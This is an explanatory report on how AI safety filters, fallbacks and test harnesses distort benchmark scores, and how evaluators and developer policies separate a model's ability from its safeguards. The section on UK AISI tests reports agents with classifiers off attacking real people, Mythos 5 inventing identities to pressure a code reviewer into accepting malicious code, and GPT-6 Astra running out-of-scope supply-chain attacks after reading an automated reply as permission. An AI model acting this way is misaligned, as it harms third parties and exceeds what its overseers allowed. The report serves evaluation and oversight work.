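Anthropic changed Fable 5's filters at least three times in its first three months. It replaced the hidden safeguard on AI development in June, added a new cyber classifier in July and narrowed the biology filter in August. A test log may not show such changes, because the fields that Anthropic documents for a block include the policy area and a short explanation but no version number for the classifier.

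### The July 2026 re-release

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and writing code that showed how to exploit one of them. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

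The behaviour in Amazon's report was fairly ordinary. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but causes more false positives in routine coding and debugging.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

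Users soon complained that the model had got worse. Gulf News' *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban. Here's what changed* reported that the underlying model had not fundamentally changed. In its announcement, Anthropic described only new safeguards and didn't explicitly state that the weights were unchanged. They probably were, since the company kept the name and had less than three weeks to change them, but outsiders can't inspect them.

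### BridgeBench's debugging score

The largest drop was on BridgeBench, a coding benchmark run by the company BridgeMind. According to the news site Decrypt, Fable 5's debugging score fell from 86.2 before the suspension to 25.9 after it. But only 3 of the 12 debugging tasks reached Fable 5. The other 9 went to Opus 4.8, and BridgeMind scored every fallback as zero.

If the 12 tasks counted equally, three perfect results would give a score of 25. The reported score is slightly higher, so BridgeMind must have weighted the tasks differently or added something else to the score. Fable 5 probably got close to full marks on the three tasks it was allowed to do. The result is therefore strong evidence that the filter blocked a lot of debugging work, but it gives almost no reason to think the model had become worse at debugging.

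A different scoring rule could have hidden the change. If BridgeMind had counted answers from the fallback model, Opus 4.8, and those answers had averaged 80 across its nine tasks, the total would have been about 86, almost the same as in June.

Twelve tasks are also too few to estimate the block rate precisely. With nine of the 12 blocked, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 43% to 95%, even if the tasks are a random sample of debugging work.

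paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, recalls that an outside tester needed only a day to show that a classifier was handing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. This is probably a reference to BridgeBench. The blog post adds that the weights were the same, which a test of this kind can make more likely but can't prove.

### Mercor's re-test

Mercor, which builds benchmarks with help from working professionals, tested Fable 5 on two benchmarks before and after the suspension. APEX-Agents consists of tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. APEX-SWE tests software engineering in two parts. In Integration, the model must connect several services into a working system. In Observability, it must find and fix a failure using the logs and measurements that running software produces.

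These are the scores in Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, as the share of tasks passed on a single attempt:

| Test | June | July | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 43.6% | 43.3% | −0.3 |
| APEX-SWE, Integration | 61.33% | 59.33% | −2.0 |
| APEX-SWE, Observability | 69.67% | 50.33% | −19.3 |

Mercor concluded that the re-released model seemed to struggle more with diagnosis than with construction. That is accurate for the deployed system, but a reader could easily take it as a claim about the underlying model.

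The fall in Fable 5's Observability score is unlikely to be chance. According to Mercor's *Best AI models for coding & software engineering work*, APEX-SWE has 200 cases, split evenly between Observability and Integration. The scores are all multiples of a third of a percentage point, which fits three attempts at each of 100 tasks. Fable 5 would then have passed 209 of 300 Observability attempts in June and 151 in July. Attempts at the same task aren't independent, so it is safer to treat each task as one observation. The standard error of the difference is then about 7 points, and the fall is nearly three times that. The 2-point fall in Integration could easily be chance.

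Two pieces of evidence suggest that the new classifier lowered the score. Anthropic had warned about debugging before Mercor published its results, and the score fell on debugging. The APEX-Agents score also stayed flat, which makes a general decline in the model less likely, because a weaker model should have done worse on bank and legal work too.

But the June test may have differed in other ways. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) says the company tested the model before its launch, and an early-access account may not have had the same filters or settings as a public one. Some attempts in the June test were probably blocked too, since about a fifth of Fable 5's Terminal-Bench attempts in Anthropic's own June tests ended with Opus 4.8.

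### Evidence that would attribute the fall to the filter

Mercor doesn't report how many attempts the filter blocked or diverted. A rough calculation shows how many it would take to explain the fall:

- If Mercor counted blocked attempts as failures, each one would have cost an average of 0.7 successes, because Fable 5 passed about 70% of attempts in June. The new classifier would have had to block an extra 28% of attempts (19.3/69.7).
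- If Mercor counted Opus 4.8's answers, each diverted attempt would have cost much less. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on APEX-SWE as a whole. If it does about as well on Observability alone, the gap between the models is 24 points, and the classifier would have had to divert an extra 79% of attempts.

Both figures assume that the filter picked attempts at random. The second looks high, but the filter rate for debugging on BridgeBench was 75%, so neither can be ruled out.

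The logs could show whether the filter caused the fall. If it did, nearly all of the 58 lost successes should be in attempts that it blocked or diverted in July, and Fable 5 should have passed the remaining tasks about as often as it did in June. If Fable 5 also did worse on tasks where the filter didn't intervene, something else must have changed, such as the model, its settings or Mercor's harness.

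As a further check, testers can run Opus 4.8 alone on the diverted tasks. Its pass rate should be close to the pass rate on those tasks in the July test, unless taking over halfway through makes a task much harder.

Mercor's leaderboard, *The AI Productivity Index for SWEs*, includes models released since the earlier test and gives Fable 5 a later score of 54.2% on Observability, about four points higher. No whole number of successes out of 300 gives that percentage, so Mercor must have changed the number of attempts or tasks. The rise could come from that change, from chance or from another adjustment to the filter.

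### When a narrower filter costs more points

A change in the score doesn't show how much the filter has changed. When the evaluator counts fallback answers, the filter lowers the score by the share of attempts it diverts multiplied by the gap between the tested model's and the fallback model's success rates on those attempts. Diverting 20% of attempts with a gap of 20 points lowers the score by 4 points. If the next model is much stronger and the gap grows to 45 points, diverting only 12% lowers the score by 5.4 points.

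Fable 5.1's safeguards may have lowered its score more than Fable 5's did, despite intervening less often. In Anthropic's June results for Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 was 3.7 points behind Mythos 5. In September, according to paddo, Fable 5.1 was 5.1 points behind Mythos 5.1, a gap Anthropic attributed to the cyber safeguards. Yet Anthropic had just reported far fewer cyber interventions with the new model. The two gaps may not be strictly comparable, and chance could account for the 1.4-point difference. Evaluators should compare block rates directly rather than infer them from scores.

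### Differences between cloud platforms

Customers can use Claude models through Anthropic's API or through cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The options for handling a block differ between these platforms, even though the model weights may be the same.

| Route | What the automatic fallback setting does |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's API, ordinary request | A fallback model answers blocked questions |
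| Anthropic's API, batch | Every item that includes the setting ends in an error |
| Google Cloud, version managed by Anthropic | A fallback model answers blocked questions |
| Inspect on Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex or Azure | Inspect ignores the setting and shows a warning |
| Inspect in batch mode | Inspect ignores the setting and shows a warning |

The first three rows come from Anthropic and the last two from UK AISI. Google Cloud offers two versions of Claude, one managed by Anthropic and one by Google, and Anthropic lists automatic fallback only for the version it manages. A paper that reports testing Claude "on Google Cloud" without specifying the version therefore leaves out a detail that could affect the score.

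Suppose a filter blocks 20 of the 100 questions in a test. Fable 5 gets 64 of the other 80 right, and Opus 4.8, the fallback model, would get 12 of the blocked ones right. Running the test in Inspect with fallback turned on gives a score of 76% through Anthropic's API. The same command on Bedrock gives 64%, because Inspect ignores the fallback setting there and scores the blocked questions as zero. Switching to batch mode lowers the score in the same way. The only sign of the problem is a warning that is easy to miss in a long log.

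Evaluators can avoid this on any platform by having their own software resend blocked questions to a second model. Anthropic's developer kit has a component for this. Resending is also the simplest option for Claude Haiku 5.5, which has safety classifiers but no automatic fallback on any platform. Without it, evaluators could end up comparing a strict score for Haiku 5.5 with a blended score for a larger Claude model.

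Even when a fallback happens, the second model may not get the same information on every platform. If Claude Sonnet 5.5 falls back to Opus 5.5, Opus can read Sonnet's stored reasoning on Anthropic's API and on the Google-managed version of Claude. On other platforms, the API drops that reasoning. This could matter in a long task, where Opus would have to continue the work without Sonnet's reasons for its approach.

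The cloud company may also add its own filters, as Microsoft does for OpenAI's models and Google does for images sent to Claude. These filters can block a question that the developer's classifiers allow. The evaluator can find out whose filter blocked a question by resending it through the developer's own API with the same settings.

A model can also become available on different platforms at different times. When Fable 5 returned on July 1, it was available only through Anthropic's own products and API, and customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had to wait. An evaluator who tested through Anthropic in June and through Amazon in August would have changed the date, the platform and possibly the filter between the two scores.

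### How the harness can trigger a block

Classifiers check both the question and what the harness adds to it, which probably helps explain why LatchBio's biology tasks had different refusal rates in two harnesses.

A request for written-out reasoning, which Anthropic's classifiers can block, is easiest to overlook in the system prompt, because the evaluator writes that prompt once and then stops thinking about it. Anthropic warns that such requests can also be in a tool description or a skill, which is a set of stored instructions for one type of task. For example, a tool for submitting answers might have a field called "reasoning", and the model receives that tool's description with every question.

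The wording of a task can also affect scores. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular web framework, compared 17 models on programming tasks and ran each task three times. One task was written like a penetration test report. Fable 5 failed it all three times, while Fable 5.1 fixed every problem in the report. Fable 5 scored 90% overall, so the security language probably caused the failures, rather than a lack of programming skill. The published result doesn't show whether a filter blocked the task or the model itself refused it. Fable 5.1's success doesn't settle this, because both its weights and its filters are new.

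In agent tasks, the text that triggers a block may appear only after the model has been working for a while. A writer for the software company exe.dev asked Fable to build a prototype of a new benchmark and later found that it had stopped, with the block categorized as "cyber". The filter had accepted the request at first, but the agent may then have written or opened something that looked like an attack, and every later request would have included it.

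An evaluator who suspects the harness can add its parts one at a time:

1. Send the bare question with no system prompt and no tools.
2. Add the system prompt.
3. Add the tool descriptions.
4. For agent tasks, add the saved conversation up to the turn on which the block occurred.

If the blocks start at the second step, the system prompt is causing them, and rewording it should remove them. The evaluator can also run a simple arithmetic question through the full harness. If the filter blocks that too, the subject of the benchmark can't be the reason. If blocks appear only at the fourth step, the evaluator can remove one tool result at a time until the conversation passes.

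Automatic fallback should be off during these checks, because a conversation that has already fallen back may go straight to the second model. A few questions are enough, and repeated blocks can put the account at risk with some providers.

Harness effects also make it risky to compare scores that different organisations produced. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic took competitors' scores in the June system card from the competitors' own published documents and didn't rerun the tests. Scores collected this way could each reflect a different prompt, set of tools and date.

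### A re-test that separates the filter from the model

To find out why a score has changed, an evaluator has to plan for the second test before running the first. The design below needs no special access.

1. *Freeze the test.* Keep the same items, prompts, tools, grader, reasoning settings, harness version, platform and type of account. Benchmarks change as well as models. In September, Mercor (2026) released a new version of APEX-Agents with revised tasks and tools, which no longer rewards noncommittal answers. Fable 5.1 scored 68.6% on it, and comparing that with Fable 5's 43.3% in July would mix up three changes at once.
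2. *Include a control group.* Take half the items from subjects that the provider doesn't filter, at about the same difficulty and length. For a test of debugging, these could be spreadsheet or data-formatting tasks.
3. *Rerun a second model.* An older model whose filters have not changed should get about the same score on both dates. If it doesn't, the harness or the grader has probably changed.
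4. *Turn fallback off and log every block.* Save the date, stop reason, category and responding model for each request, and run each item several times.
5. *Compare the same items.* Calculate the change separately for items that the model answered on both dates and for items that the filter newly blocked.

Here is the last step for an invented test with 100 debugging tasks and one attempt at each:

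| Tasks | Number | Correct in June | Correct in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered on both dates | 65 | 49 | 48 |
| Answered in June, blocked in July | 30 | 21 | 0 |
| Blocked on both dates | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 48 |

The strict score fell by 22 points, from 70% to 48%. New blocks account for 21 of those points, and changes in the model's answers account for one. Without the log, the evaluator would have seen only the total drop.

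The control group helps to rule out other causes. If debugging scores fell by 22 points and spreadsheet scores by 2, about 20 points of the fall are specific to debugging. A rough version of this calculation on Mercor's results, with Integration as the control, gives a fall of about 17 points specific to Observability. The true figure could be larger, because Integration tasks also involve code and the new classifier may have affected some of them.

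The combination of results points to a likely cause:

| Block rate | Score on items answered both times | Control group | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Same | Same | The filter became stricter |
| Same | Lower | Lower | The model, its settings or the harness changed |
| Same | Lower | Same | The model got worse at this subject, or an undeclared intervention weakened its answers |
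| Higher | Lower | Lower | Both the filter and something else changed |

This method can't detect a change in the model that affects only the blocked items. If a provider retrained a model to be worse at exploit writing and also blocked every exploit-writing task, the logs would show only the blocks.

A provider may also change its filter during a long test. To detect this, the evaluator can send the same small set of questions every day, some harmless and some that the filter blocks about half the time. If the filter has been blocking 10 of 20 borderline questions and one day blocks 18, the provider has probably changed something, and the evaluator shouldn't pool results from before and after that day.

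The published result should give the date, score and block rate for both tests, for example "70% on June 10 with 5% blocked, 48% on July 3 with 35% blocked".

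## Testing the model with its filters switched off

Comparing block rates can show that a filter lowered a score, but not how the model would have done on the blocked questions. Measuring that requires running the model without the filter. There are four ways to do this.

| Route | What it removes | What remains | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own tests | Any or all of the filters | The model's own refusals, unless the developer uses a version trained without them | The developer's staff |
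| Outside tests with classifiers disabled | The classifiers that the developer agrees to switch off | The model's own refusals and any other filters | Government institutes and a few other chosen testers |
| A restricted version, such as Mythos 5 | Usually the safeguards for the customer's own field | The model's own refusals and the filters for other fields | Vetted customers |
| Open weights on the evaluator's own computers | All the provider's filters | The model's own refusals | Anyone with the hardware, if the developer has published the weights |

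Early access doesn't necessarily remove the filters, so it isn't on the list. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 before the model launched in June 2026, but with the filters on and Opus 4.8 as the fallback.

### Developers' own tests

Anthropic ran its cyber tests of Mythos 5 with all safeguards off, but the model could still decline a task. For part of the biology testing, Anthropic used a helpful-only version that was much less likely to decline, so its failures are better evidence that the model can't do a task.

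OpenAI also relied on its own tests when it rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity. It reported that the model had broken out of a web browser's protections and, separately, taken full control of a hardened operating system. An outside evaluator with an ordinary account can't check claims like these, because the public version has safeguards against this kind of work. The developer also chooses the tasks and decides which results to publish.

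### UK AISI's tests with classifiers off

UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute can disable developers' cyber classifiers because it is a trusted testing partner. The institute does this to measure the most a model can do. In July 2026 the practice caused a security incident.

UK AISI tested seven models on two simulated computer networks, in 122 runs. It had switched off the cyber classifiers and deliberately given the models internet access. In 10 of the runs, the agents took action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

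Only one of the 10 runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine must have used Mythos 5. The rates were therefore 9 of 43 runs (21%) for Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 (3%) for Sol. They are a poor guide to ordinary use, because ordinary users would have had the classifiers in place and because, in some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the rules. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the missing classifiers. UK AISI accepted that its set-up had contributed, but said it had not expected behaviour this severe.

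AISI promised tighter controls on internet access, and monitoring that could stop a test in progress. On October 1, it published an update on its security changes and the remaining work.

By then it had also tested GPT-6 Astra, before the model's public release. The cyber classifiers were off again, but this time the model had no internet access, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. It worked in a simulation that included imitation websites and developers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the share of runs in which each model completed an attack on software outside the scope of the test:

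- GPT-6 Astra: 29.2%
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3%
- GPT-5.5: none

Astra still did this occasionally after UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, so the same test run through the public API might have produced mostly blocks. A reader could then have concluded that Astra was harmless or incapable.

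But other things besides the classifiers could prevent an attack. Astra often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. In the other runs, it may have been unable to complete an attack or chosen not to. The 29.2% therefore reflects both ability and willingness, and Astra's ability alone could be higher.

The simulation protected real people but made the results harder to interpret. UK AISI said the main limitation was that the model might have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently. Open internet access would have made the test more realistic, but the July incident had shown how dangerous that could be.

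### Why a zero means more without filters

In December 2026, UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

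UK AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so blocks can't have caused Sol's failures. All three models might have scored zero through the public API, and the test would then have shown no difference between them.

Even with the filters switched off, a score can still understate what a model can do. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). UK AISI thought a larger budget, better agent software or human guidance could improve the results. Sol might also do better under those conditions.

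Some features of the test made it easier than a real attack. Nobody was defending the network, and a router mistake gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the network's design, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

### Open weights and hosted copies

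An evaluator who downloads a model's weights and runs them locally avoids all the provider's filters, account rules and fallbacks. The model's refusal training remains, but someone with the weights can often reverse it.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed ones. According to a footnote, the institute did not use the developers' own hosting services, but it could have run the open models on its own computers or used another company's hosted copies. Hosting companies can add filters too, so evaluators should ideally report which they used.

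Filters don't seem to have affected this test much. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, and UK AISI got past the refusals by retrying those tasks a few times. UK AISI concluded that the two open models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier.

A second evaluation shows why both sides of such a comparison need the same treatment. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, a few days before the planned release of the model's weights. They almost certainly used a hosted copy, since they mention that the hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run.

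Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks. The institutes switched off the closed US models' system-level safeguards "to reduce refusals". On ExploitBench, the most capable of those US models achieved the most serious type of exploit on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

With the filters on, Kimi K3 could have appeared more capable than Fable 5. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts on the same benchmark. An evaluator who counted flagged attempts as failures would have given Fable 5 a score below 1%, while Kimi K3 scored 32% on the benchmark's overall scale, which gives credit for partial progress. A government that relied on that comparison could misjudge which country's models were ahead.

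Running a model locally could also change its score, because the evaluator may store the weights less precisely to save memory or use different software to run them. But a provider can't alter or withdraw a copy already downloaded, so another laboratory can repeat the test years later. Evaluators can't run closed models such as GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5 locally.

### The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues

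Researchers have also tested unfiltered models by giving them to people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run in summer 2025, with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. For safety, the researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate.

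In the trial, 77 people could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while 76 others had only the internet. The main measure was how many people in each group completed the three core tasks. Four people with the models did (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%), so the trial found no significant benefit from the models.

Safety filters didn't block useful answers, because the models "did not have safety classifiers enabled". The models themselves may still have declined some requests.

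The low success rate is a more likely reason the trial found no difference. The team had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, nearly three times the actual figure. At the actual rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with the models more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by about three quarters.

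Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

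The models' mistakes are more informative with the classifiers switched off. In the molecular cloning task, the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. No filter weakened or replaced those answers, so the errors came from the models or from the way novices questioned them.

The trial therefore measured neither the public versions of these models nor the most that the models could do. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of worst-case risk. The models are also old now, and the newest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, arrived only in the last few weeks of the trial.

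### Keeping test questions secret

An evaluator's questions to a closed model go to the developer's servers even when the filters are off. If those questions later end up in training data, a future model could score well by reproducing memorized answers.

That risk probably explains why the ARC Prize Foundation withheld its private questions from Fable 5 under Anthropic's 30-day retention rule. WireByte's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Requires Data Retention for Safety* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason for the rule as "trust and safety purposes". Stored conversations can help a company find misuse that its filters missed. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the foundation offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over its private questions.

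The dispute may have been at least partly settled. On July 24, the foundation published verified scores for a later Anthropic model in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), including 90.4% on the "semi-private" questions of its second test, which it doesn't publish but sends to companies' models. Opus 5 isn't a Fable model, though, so the 30-day rule may not have applied to it. A headline in The Decoder compared Opus 5 with Fable 5 on the foundation's newest test, so Fable 5 apparently had a score by then. It isn't clear whether Anthropic had made an exception or that score came from public questions.

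Government institutes face the same problem with their tests of dangerous abilities, and a leak could do more damage because the questions may be sensitive. Running open weights locally avoids the problem, since nothing goes back to the developer.

### The choice of testers

Developers have good reasons to limit unfiltered access. OpenAI's safeguards for Astra have to deal with both attackers using the model and the model taking unauthorised action by itself. Disabling the classifiers removes a defence against both, and a stolen login to an unfiltered account would be very valuable to a criminal. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also introduced stricter isolation, encrypted saved copies of the model and monitored sessions in which it used tools. Protections like these also have to work at every outside tester. The July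 incident happened at a government institute that specialises in AI security, and a small university group would probably find the risks harder to manage.

The drawback is that companies choose who examines their products. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its agreements with the two institutes as voluntary. A tester that could lose its access has a reason to be lenient. UK AISI's report on Astra's unsanctioned attacks was unflattering to OpenAI, which is some evidence that the institute hasn't been too lenient so far. Outsiders can't tell whether it has withheld other findings.

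Independent replication is even harder. Most evaluators couldn't independently test Mythos 5 because Anthropic hadn't released it publicly. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* said that nobody could, but UK AISI was testing the model by late July. A university laboratory can't rerun the Astra simulation with the classifiers off to check the 29.2% figure. Two governments tested Kimi K3 jointly, so neither was checking the other's result.

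Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that even an unfiltered API isn't enough for a proper audit. An auditor who can only send questions and read answers may miss some of the model's abilities. With access to the weights and internal activations, the auditor can attack the model more effectively, study how it produces an answer and retrain it to see what it will do once it stops refusing. Information about the training data and methods would also help the auditor decide what to test.

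UK AISI's work supports part of this argument, since some of its Model Transparency team's research requires a model's weights. CAISI's experience with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent also suggests that more access leads to better tests. OpenAI gave CAISI early access, which helped it understand how the product was built. CAISI later found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker, then combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time.

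Giving auditors a model's weights is riskier than switching off a classifier for them, because the developer can cancel an account but can't recall a stolen copy of the model. Casper and colleagues acknowledge the danger and propose technical, physical and legal protections. For example, auditors could work on the developer's premises, so the weights never leave. That would reduce the risk of theft, but the developer would still decide who was allowed in.

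## How safety policies separate a model's ability from its safeguards

The largest AI developers publish policies on models that could help someone cause a catastrophe. Under these policies, developers assess a model's ability separately from its safeguards. They first judge whether the model has reached a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. If it has, they judge whether its safeguards are good enough for release. Anthropic calls this an "if-then" commitment.

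If the developer tests the model's ability with the safeguards on, the reasoning becomes circular. Suppose a model can write working exploits, but its filters block 95% of an exploit-writing test. The score stays below the threshold, so the developer concludes that the model doesn't need strong filters. That conclusion is true only while the filters stay on.

### Three policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches "Critical" if it could create a new kind of threat.

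Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests. Reaching a preset score on one of them suggests that the model may have crossed a capability threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results in a Capabilities Report. It can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or first ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI also writes a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could contribute to severe harm, the protections against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. The committee then makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

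Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses different names for similar steps. An "inherent risk assessment" estimates the risks a model could contribute to without mitigations, and a "residual risk assessment" estimates the risk that remains with mitigations in place. If a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, one of the framework's main thresholds, the residual risk assessment also draws on a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 the company added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but less severe risks.

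Anthropic has changed the structure of its policy the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) matched each threshold with required safeguards and had separate reports on capabilities and safeguards. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July 8 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has thresholds, but a single Risk Report now covers the abilities of all the company's public models, their safeguards and the remaining risk. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months and must explain in each one whether the benefits justify the risks. The company no longer sets fixed lists of controls for future models because it found them too rigid.

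| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | April 2025 | July 2026 | April 2026 |
| Areas with thresholds | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment |
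| Where the safeguards are judged | Safeguards Report | Risk Report | Residual risk assessment |
| Rule on testing without safeguards | Yes, for refusals | None, though the 2025 version had one | None in the rules for assessing inherent risk |

Anthropic's list has no threshold for cyberattacks. In 2025 the company described them only as an ability that needed further study. Yet its cyber filters are among the strictest that evaluators have encountered. So a blocked request doesn't show that the developer has formally found the model to have a dangerous ability in that subject.

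Whether a company releases a model can also depend on what other companies have done. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. It would first have to judge that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind considers what other publicly available models can do and how well their developers protect them. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on arguments about what other companies have done. A company may therefore release a model even if its safeguards don't reduce the risk to a low level.

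In all three policies, the company that built the model makes both judgements. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomed Anthropic's new reports but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic has promised an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information, or if the Trust asks for a review. The reviewers comment on the company's evidence and reasoning, but the policy doesn't require them to repeat any tests.

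### The clauses on testing without safeguards

*Elicitation* means getting a model to perform as well as it can. OpenAI aims to measure everything a capable attacker could get out of a model, so it tests at the highest settings, with the best available agent software, and uses "a version of the model that has a negligible rate of safety-based refusals". OpenAI says this may require a separate variant, and it treats any result as a lower bound because attackers may later find better methods.

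The clause doesn't mention classifiers, so a strict reader could argue that it covers only the model's own refusals. But a test full of classifier blocks would clearly defeat the clause's purpose.

OpenAI has a more specific rule for *sandbagging*, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. If testers can't overcome the sandbagging, they should use a cautious upper estimate of what the model would have scored. The framework doesn't require this for blocked answers, but the same approach would make sense for them. If a model's true score on a test of dangerous abilities could be from 60% to 80%, the developer would compare 80% with the threshold.

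Anthropic had the clearest rule in 2025. It told staff to assume that attackers might get past the safeguards or steal the model. Staff were therefore to do their "testing on models without safety mechanisms (such as harmlessness training)". At a minimum, they had to train the test version to refuse as little as possible. If the tests couldn't rule out a dangerous ability, Anthropic would act as though the model had it.

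Anthropic's 2026 policy no longer promises to test models without safeguards. It promises more generally to put significant effort into investigating the case that a model is risky. Anthropic still ran at least some tests of Mythos 5 without safeguards, but readers have to check the details of each test to see whether safeguards were in place.

Google DeepMind doesn't mention refusals or filters in its rules for inherent risk assessment. It says only that it will "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations", which means good agent software and enough computing power. However, it defines a Critical Capability Level as one at which a model could pose a heightened risk "absent mitigation measures", and it counts safety training as a mitigation. This implies that Google DeepMind should remove filters and refusal training, but the company doesn't state this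 as a rule.

Removing the safeguards doesn't guarantee a good test either. When Anthropic (2026) reviewed the first year of its policy, it found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated a model was low. Using these techniques is separate from turning off the filters, so a model card that reports only "safeguards off" could still describe a weak test.

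### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds depend on what a model could do to protected systems. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes an obstacle to large-scale cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice.

A model can also reach Critical in either of two ways. The first is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits of every severity for them, using suitable tools but no human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

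On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. It later confirmed the rating, making Astra its first model at that level in cybersecurity. The browser and operating-system break-ins that OpenAI reported fit the part of the definition about exploits. But they cover only two systems and the definition requires many, so OpenAI presumably also relied on other evidence. The framework allows this because a threshold decision can rest on judgement about all the evidence, not only on test scores.

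Under the framework, OpenAI should have run these tests on a version of Astra that rarely refused. UK AISI's tests of Astra's unsanctioned attacks, run with classifiers turned off, are more relevant to the safeguards against a model that misbehaves on its own.

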